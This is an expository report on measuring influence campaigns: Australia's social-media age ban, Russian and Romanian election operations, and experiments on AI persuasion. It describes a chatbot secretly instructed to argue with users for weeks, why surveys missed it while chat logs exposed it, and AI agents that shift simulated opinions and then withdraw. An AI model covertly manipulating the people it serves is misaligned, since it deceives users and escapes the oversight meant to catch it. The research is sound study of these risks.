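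The researchers could much sooner measure whether the platforms were complying. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* presents this as the most important number in the evaluation and calls the fall in accounts "real, but partial". By the end of March, less than four months after the law took effect, the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, which, like the investigations, did not require evidence about anyone's health.

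If enforcement improves, the later surveys will have more to measure. Both eSafety and Barnes and colleagues scheduled 12-month follow-ups for late 2026, and eSafety plans another a year later. eSafety also intends to link its survey to school test results and medical treatment and prescription records. These records could show changes that children don't report, but researchers will still need to know which children stopped using social media, and why, to attribute those changes to the law.

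## Covert campaigns in the 2016 US and 2024 Romanian elections

Researchers usually learn about a covert campaign only after it has reached its audience, because the people behind it hide who they are. The researchers who evaluated Australia's age limit, by contrast, knew its start date in advance.

Blaming a covert campaign for an election result requires establishing who ran it, whom it reached, and whether it changed the result. Account data or payment records can identify the organisers, and a platform's records can show which users had the posts in their feeds, but none of these can show how those users would have voted without the campaign.

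### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social-media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Researchers have traced its activity on US platforms from 2015 to 2017. US investigators concluded that it tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election and to polarise the electorate.

The platforms gave Congress figures on the campaign's reach on 31 October 2017, almost a year after the election. Facebook said that 126 million of its users might have seen the campaign's content over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months. These totals showed that the campaign was large, but not whether many people saw it occasionally or a few saw it constantly. The special counsel Robert Mueller and the Senate Intelligence Committee published reports on the campaign in 2019.

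In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured Americans' exposure to the campaign and looked for an effect on their votes. They used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The respondents answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the election, and reported afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts sent by accounts the respondents followed in the eight months before the election, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had since identified as Russian.

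The study depended on a survey that began before the platforms disclosed the campaign. An earlier study of the agency's influence was limited to data from late 2017, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

### Few people saw most of the posts

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds. But 1% of the survey's respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom probably needed no persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

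In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from US politicians and 106 from national news organisations. In a typical week, more than half of the respondents had no Russian posts in their feeds.

The researchers compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move measurably towards Trump's positions on eight issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitudes, the data rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is more than twice the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival on students' mental health, so the study could have missed a modest change in attitudes.

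The result for votes is more informative. The central estimate is that the posts lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Clinton's easiest route to victory would have been to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Trump's widest margin was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. The upper end of the interval looks large enough to matter there, especially as a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter:

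0.78 × 2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points

If Twitter use and exposure in Wisconsin resembled the national average, even the upper end of the range would have changed the margin by less than half of what Clinton needed to win the state.

This calculation also assumes no confounding. Eady and colleagues stress that they can't confidently interpret their estimates as causal, since the agency chose its targets and users chose whom to follow. Comparing people with their own earlier answers reduces the problem, but it still assumes that people with more and less exposure would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers also knew only which posts were in a person's feed, not which ones the person read.

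### What the Twitter study left out

The study has no data on what Americans saw on Facebook, which had about 3.5 times as many US users as Twitter in 2016. It also does not cover the theft and release of Democratic emails, a separate part of the Russian effort.

The comparison among Twitter users would also have missed effects that spread through the news. If leaked emails led television channels to spend a week on a subject that hurt Clinton, viewers who had never used Twitter could have changed their minds. The experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook miss such effects for the same reason.

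Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation about Russian influence led people to question whether Trump's presidency was legitimate, and may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This effect on society would have come from publicity about the campaign, so it need not depend on who had seen the original posts.

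### Romania annuls a presidential election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist with no party backing, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute. The gap was visible as soon as officials counted the votes, but its cause was much harder to establish. The polls might have missed many of his supporters, and others might have turned to him late for reasons unrelated to any covert campaign.

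The European Court of Human Rights set out what happened next in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). On 28 November, Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence reported cyberattacks aimed at influencing the election and said that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labelling him as a candidate. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a recount. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's statement. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

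The judges relied on the declassified notes and objected to how Georgescu had campaigned. He had declared no spending, which they found impossible to reconcile with the scale of his campaign. His promotional material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires for election advertising. The judges also found that the opaque use of digital technology and AI had given him an unfair advantage. They concluded that these irregularities had distorted the vote, but they did not estimate how many votes had changed.

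### Who was responsible, and did it matter?

Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who had lost in the first round, went further than the judges. Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart* quotes him as saying the documents showed results "blatantly distorted due to Russia's interference". In *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs more cautiously describes a fraudulent campaign "possibly supported by Russia".

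Later inquiries have not settled the matter. In November 2026, Nicușor Dan, who became president after the repeat election, said the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He then clarified that he was describing the legal basis of the decision and was not ruling out a Russian attempt to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

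Dan had promised an official report on the annulment a year and a half earlier. Popescu and Vochin (2026), in *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*, report that by August 2026 its planned scope had grown to cover two decades of Russian covert action against Romania and Europe. Prosecutors opened a criminal file in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints about the annulment. Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, reports that the file concerns the events and does not name a suspect.

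Many critics of the annulment did not support Georgescu. Elena Lasconi, the liberal who was due to face him in the run-off, called it "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision extreme and pointed out that the same court had declined to annul the first round four days earlier. The court cancelled about nine million votes, more than three quarters of them for candidates other than Georgescu, without evidence that the campaign had changed enough votes to affect the result.

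Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and argued that the accusations were unsubstantiated. The court declared the application inadmissible in February 2025 because the right to free elections that he relied on protects only elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. It therefore never ruled on whether the evidence was good enough.

In the Constitutional Court's defence, nobody could have measured the effect in the two weeks between the rounds. To repeat the American study for TikTok, researchers would have needed to survey voters before the campaign and record what appeared in their feeds. Rules on campaign spending would also have little force if courts could apply them only after measuring how many votes the money had won. This is a reasonable argument for acting on a breach of the rules, but it does not settle whether the penalty should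 be a fine or a new election, and it does not support Ciolacu's claim that interference had distorted the result.

| | United States, 2016 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the campaign? | The Internet Research Agency, according to platform disclosures in 2017 and official reports in 2019 | Still disputed in late 2026 |
| Whom did it reach? | Platform totals in 2017, and a breakdown of Twitter users in 2023 | Officials described massive exposure on TikTok in November 2024 |
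| Did it change the result? | No detectable effect of Twitter posts, in a study published in 2023 | The court did not estimate an effect |

The estimate of the campaign's effect on US votes appeared six years after the election, too late to influence any decision about the result. Romania's judges were able to act 12 days after the first round only because they did not wait for such an estimate.

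### Grading campaigns by how far they spread

Companies that find covert campaigns on their services face a similar choice. Many of them grade a campaign with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis firm Graphika, published in 2020. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), it lets analysts assess a campaign's impact without measuring any change in people's behaviour. It has six categories:

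| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spreading beyond its original community |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
| 3 | Several platforms, with signs of reaching genuine audiences there |
| 4 | News media outside the social platforms |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people who repeat or respond to it |
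| 6 | A policy response, or a call for violence |

The scale suits the evidence companies have. A platform can count views, followers and shares, and an AI company can see what its users asked a chatbot to write and then search for the text online. Neither normally knows what readers believed beforehand or has a comparable group of people who didn't see the posts. A company can also ban accounts for breaking its rules on covert influence without knowing whether they changed anyone's mind.

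OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how the company assigns such a grade. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research organisation whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. It checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. Typical social-media posts got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The website dated from February 2025 and the report from August 2026, so even this kind of check took about 18 months to become public.

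Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had put a Chinese campaign in Category One. OpenAI added that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion, citing the posts' little or no engagement. Such low engagement makes a large effect unlikely, but it is not a measure of public opinion.

In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian influence campaign Category Five and an Iranian one Category Four. Most of the campaigns it tracks are rated One or Two, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The Iranian campaign ranked high because its operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Yet the articles often drew few comments or reactions. A Category Four campaign can therefore have fewer readers than a popular post that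 stays on one platform.

The Russian rating rested partly on a chain of events that began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish outlet covered one such event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. His response shows that the story spread from Peru to Poland, but not that it changed anyone's views. The operatives' own reports are no better evidence of impact, because the operatives also took credit for events they had not caused.

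The 2016 campaign would rank at least in Category Three on the scale, because it ran on both Facebook and Twitter and most of its exposure on Twitter came from ordinary users sharing its posts. Eady and colleagues nevertheless found no detectable effect on the people who had its posts in their feeds.

A low rating on the Breakout Scale can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but not for those that succeed without wide exposure. It cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found a commercial service using its model Claude to run fake social-media personas for clients. Anthropic said such operations require new measures because they work by building relationships and joining communities. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI systems.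 A chatbot that changed its users' opinions in private might produce no public posts for analysts to rate on the Breakout Scale.

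## AI chatbots that persuade: experiments with follow-up

Private conversations with a chatbot may leave no public trace, but whoever runs the chatbot can record them all. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot, secretly instructed it to argue with some of its users, and measured both what it said and how those users' opinions changed.

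### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to become familiar with it before the experiment began. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The control group and the third group used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, members of the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

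The chatbot had a covert instruction to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once, when a conversation had already turned to a subject such as jobs, money or taxes. Otherwise, it was not supposed to mention the policy. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday conversations offer a way to bring it up.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved people's views 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the chatbot's side. A single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 1-point shift has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

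The researchers also asked everyone one question about basic income each week. The stealth group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the estimated differences, from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, did not grow over time. Anyone relying on these surveys would not have detected the campaign while it was running.

The tenfold gap partly reflects when the researchers measured each effect. They measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.059 SD when the window was widened to seven days. This pattern is consistent with rapid decay, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who had a recent opening, so these people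 may have differed in other ways.

Velez and colleagues planned a second final survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but didn't run it because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown whether the open conversation would still have had a much larger effect after a month.

### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks it had raised it with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered the subject. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

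Other political subjects would have given chatbots even fewer chances to persuade. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, less than six weeks before the US midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude that week were about elections or voting.

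The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't explain the whole result. People in the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the entire effect came from people who had such a conversation, the average effect on them was about 0.07 SD (0.034 / 0.51), which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views changed no more.

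A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a real argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The models themselves were persuasive enough, since in a separate test a single open conversation moved views on basic income by 0.56 SD with one of the chatbot's two underlying models and by 0.82 SD with the other.

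A more determined company could have trained its model to persuade or raised the subject more often, but it would have run a greater risk of being noticed. Even with this restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend or keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the eight weeks. They may have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

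### Conversation logs compared with opinion surveys

Velez and colleagues measured both the chatbot's behaviour and its users' opinions, so their experiment allows a direct comparison of the two as ways to detect influence. They used an automatic classifier to count the conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The stealth group averaged 1.21 of these conversations per person, compared with about 0.01 in the other groups.

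| Signal | Difference between the stealth group and others | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversations per person | 1.208 | 0.057 | 21 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.128 SD | 0.046 SD | 2.8 |
| Views on basic income, final survey | 0.034 SD | 0.018 SD | 1.9 |
| Views on basic income, weekly surveys | −0.020 to 0.023 SD | 0.017 to 0.020 SD | 1.2 at most |

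The difference in conversations is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in opinions is smaller than the study's minimum detectable effect, which is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.05 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical experiment would find it statistically significant by the usual two-sided test slightly less than half the time. The result counted as significant because the researchers had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the direction the chatbot argued.

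Based on these standard errors, a study would have needed about 55 people to reliably detect the difference in conversations and about 5,600, roughly a hundred times as many, to detect the difference in opinions.

Within the first week, 29% of the people assigned arguments for basic income had encountered the subject, as had 16% of those assigned arguments against it. Comparing their chat logs with the control group's would probably have exposed the instruction about seven weeks before the final survey.

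An outside investigator would have a much harder task. The researchers wrote the instruction, so they knew the topic and which side the chatbot would take with each person. They could also search every conversation and compare the chatbot with an otherwise identical one. Not knowing the topic would not necessarily prevent detection. An auditor who tested 1,000 topics at once would need a difference of about four standard errors instead of two to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 21 is well above that. Getting access to private conversations and finding a fair comparison for them would be the bigger problem. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead send a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and watch for changes in its answers.

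Measuring the effect with opinion surveys also depended on knowing the topic, because somebody had to decide to ask about basic income, and on knowing which way each person had been pushed. The chatbot argued with both supporters and opponents, so its effects would have largely cancelled out in an ordinary poll. It moved opponents by about 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, and there were nearly twice as many supporters, so average support in the stealth group would have risen by less than 0.01 SD. A company promoting a particular policy would presumably push everyone the same way, which would be easier to detect.

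An investigator who found the covert arguments in the logs would have had excellent evidence of an attempt to influence people, but couldn't have told from the logs whether the campaign was working or doing any harm.

### What remains after weeks or months

The longest follow-up of persuasive AI conversations so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In its experiments on political opinions, people in the UK discussed one of ten policies by text message with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and champion debaters. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten), and 2,782 of them, about two thirds, rated the policies a second time.

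AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI therefore kept a larger share of its effect (14% compared with 5%), but these shares are too uncertain to show that AI's effect fades more slowly. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. People who came back may also differ from those who didn't, although the return rate was similar for AI and human conversations.

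In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation. But the first donations had already gone to the charity. An effect that disappears within months can still change a one-time decision, such as a vote, if the conversation takes place shortly before it.

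Earlier studies followed people for no more than about two months and found very different rates of decay:

| What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' feelings towards Republicans | 1 week | A small part |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it, as far as the study could tell |
| Opinions on UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
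| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All of it, as far as the study could tell |

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A small reduction in animosity remained a week later, and it was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

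*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* estimated an effect of 0.187 points both immediately after the dialogue and two weeks later. The study detected no decay, but with only 400 participants, the confidence interval for the change between the two dates is wide, from about −0.09 to +0.09. Almost half of the effect could have disappeared without being detected.

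*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gives a more precise result. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model then tried to refute those reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, and the article reported no significant further change after ten days or two months. The confidence interval for the change over two months extended only about 2.3 points on either side of the estimate.

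In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error, and the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September and still describe a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The 16.8-point figure comes from the original analysis, but there is little reason to doubt the main finding.

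It isn't clear why this effect lasted when others faded. One possibility is that people seldom hear new arguments for the theory they have given up, whereas party politics and government policy are in the news every day. None of these studies tested that explanation.

### Why two measurements can't fix a decay curve

A study that measures an effect immediately and again after ten months shows how much the effect fell, but not when. The table gives three hypothetical ways an effect could fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in that time.

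| Path | At the start | After 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same proportion disappears every month | 12.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 60% disappears in the first month, and the rest fades slowly | 12.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| All but 1.9 points fades with a half-life of one week | 12.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A survey a month after the conversations could find an effect between 2.4 and 10.7 points. On the first path, the influence would be detectable for several months. On the third, most of it would be gone within weeks, but the small remainder might last for years.

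The first path has a half-life of about 3.6 months. Even if its shape is right, the half-life could be anywhere from about two to five months, given the confidence interval for the final measurement.

The one-month result from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* fits a curve like the second better than the first. After one month, 36–42% of the effect remained, whereas a loss of 17% a month, as on the first path, would have left 83%. But if the effect kept losing 60% every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so the decay would have to slow over time to fit both studies' results. The two studies used different AI models and persuasion methods, however, so their results may not belong on the same curve.

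Measuring the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a short pilot in which the chatbot either defended social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. They paid participants to discuss the subject, so most of them probably encountered the arguments. They then repeated their questions six times:

| Weeks since the first measurement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
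|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (SD) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. The estimates fit a constant rate of decay with a half-life of four weeks, but they fit a quick fall to about 0.07 SD with no further decay just as well. After a year, the effect would be close to zero under the first curve and still about 0.07 SD under the second. Telling the curves apart would take many more participants and more surveys.

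### Changing minds and getting people to act

Opinion surveys can also miss influence on what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models promote real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs to 14,779 UK adults. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In two studies, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

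The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could draw on all the others.

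These correlations are imprecise because they rest on few conditions. A standard formula gives a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to predict.

A further analysis gives a better reason to think that the effects on opinions and on signing are distinct. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who had. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people support a petition and 100 of them would sign it anyway. If an AI system persuades another 80 supporters to sign, signatures rise by 80%, but support in a poll stays at 40%.

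A monitoring programme that tracked only opinions would miss this kind of influence, so it would also need to count actions such as voting, donating and signing petitions. Television advertising in US presidential campaigns also seems to have worked mostly by affecting who turned out to vote. Similarly, a pre-release test of AI systems that measures only changes in opinion may not identify the system that is best at getting people to act.

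Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions that took little effort, within minutes of a conversation that people had been paid to have. Their results don't show whether AI can as easily change more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated. The absence of a donation effect after four and a half months is also a reason not to assume that a willingness to act lasts.

### Simulated opinions that outlast their cause

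Like the experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook, these experiments can't show what happens when a whole community changes together. People who changed their minds at the same time might reinforce each other's new opinions, which could make the effect last longer.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated such a community. Their online discussion about abortion had 200 participants, most of whom began on the same side, and 80 added AI agents that always argued for the other side. It lasted 50 rounds. When the researchers removed the agents after round 10, the minority side ended about 1 percentage point larger than it would have been without them. When they removed the agents after round 30, it ended 5.5 points larger, even though the agents had been gone for 20 rounds.

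The 200 participants were language models rather than people, each with a profile based on a real Reddit user, and they wrote posts in response to other recent posts. Their "beliefs" were the positions an automatic classifier assigned to those posts. A model whose input is full of one side's arguments may keep producing similar text after the agents have gone because the other participants' posts still contain those arguments. People also forget, lose interest and hear about abortion from sources outside the discussion. A simulated round doesn't correspond to any number of days, so the result can't show how long a real shift would last.

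He and colleagues checked their simulated users against the Reddit data. With profiles, the models adopted their assigned starting positions much more accurately than without them, and their positions changed more realistically over time. This is some evidence that the models wrote like particular users, but not that the agents' arguments would have persuaded those users.

The results also varied greatly by topic. When the agents stayed for all 50 rounds of the simulation, they enlarged the opposing side by 33 points on capitalism but by only half a point on feminism. On abortion the gain was 12.5 points, more than twice what remained when the agents left after round 30. The researchers nevertheless describe leaving at round 30 as statistically equivalent to staying until the end. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the results differed widely between runs. They present the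 work as a proof of concept, and it is too weak to support an estimate of how long influence lasts among people.

The simulation describes a plausible problem for investigators. If coordinated accounts withdrew once an opinion had taken hold, a platform could mistake the shift for a natural change of mind. An investigation that began only after the shift became visible would find none of those accounts still active. The early study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had a similar problem.

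## Words that language models favour: an effect seen within two years

Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can trace their influence by counting those words, without seeing anyone's conversations. Researchers had measured the effect on scientific abstracts about 18 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, whereas the study of Facebook's effects on students' mental health came out 18 years after the network's launch. Researchers have found it harder to establish whether people have also begun to use these words in their own speech.

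### Excess words in medical abstracts

Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing the deaths in a year with the number that earlier years would lead them to expect. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They used 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they projected the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much influence:

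expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share instead, which keeps the estimates cautious. The excess is the observed share minus the expected one.

In 2024, the share of PubMed abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this is roughly 78,000 extra abstracts. If AI tools caused the excess, they must have processed at least that many abstracts, or 5.2% of the total. This is a lower bound, because AI can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it edits would have contained the word anyway.

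Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises the lower bound. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. They released a preprint of the study in June 2024.

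The kinds of words that became more common made the cause easier to identify. In 2021 the researchers found 190 words that appeared much more often than expected, almost all of them related to the pandemic, such as "respiratory". In 2024 they found 454, most of them verbs and adjectives that suit any subject. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. A new disease or research topic would not make such words more common, but ChatGPT was already known to favour them.

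### A tighter estimate

Two of the same researchers and a colleague refined the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, an excess of 17 points. AI can only add "these" to an abstract that would otherwise lack it, which is true of 67 abstracts in every 100. It did so in 17 of those 67, so it must have processed at least 25% of them. If AI use is equally common among the other 33, then AI processed at least 25% of all abstracts.

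With longer lists of words, the researchers estimated these shares of papers written with some help from AI:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures may be somewhat too high because the refinement assumes that authors who use AI would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. Before 2023, these words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and AI use is now highest in those countries. The projection from 2018–2022 also becomes less reliable every year. Still, Holzwarth and colleagues cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, so the estimates are at least plausible.

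Other kinds of writing changed quickly too. Pew Research Center counted words and phrases typical of AI in 490,000 English-language web pages and found 11.9 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023, 21.4 in the second half and 26.0 in early 2026. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that in news writing, the words AI overused most became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. However, the AI-favoured words declined in eight of the 34 languages.

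### Do people now talk like ChatGPT?

All of these figures could reflect AI-generated text. If ChatGPT put "delve" in an author's abstract, the author may still never use the word in conversation. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish words ChatGPT inserted from words authors borrowed for their own writing, though they expect borrowing to be rarer and slower.

Spontaneous speech is a better test because people choose their words as they talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words that language models favour in podcasts, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The latest version, from July 2026, covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. To exclude scripted programmes, they required at least two speakers who took turns, and trained a classifier to recognise unscripted speech from the audio.

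They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They took 100 words whose frequency had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and combined some of them into a weighted average, called a synthetic control, that matched "delve" as closely as possible. They chose only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out those closest in meaning to "delve". If ChatGPT leads people to say "delve" instead of "explore", it changes the frequency of both words, so "explore" would make a poor comparison.

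In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed as sharply from its own control. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly rarer. Any change was therefore concentrated among people likely to encounter a lot of AI-written text.

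Other words that ChatGPT strongly favours also tended to become more common. Of the 36 words it favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls (13 clearly) and eight fell (two clearly).

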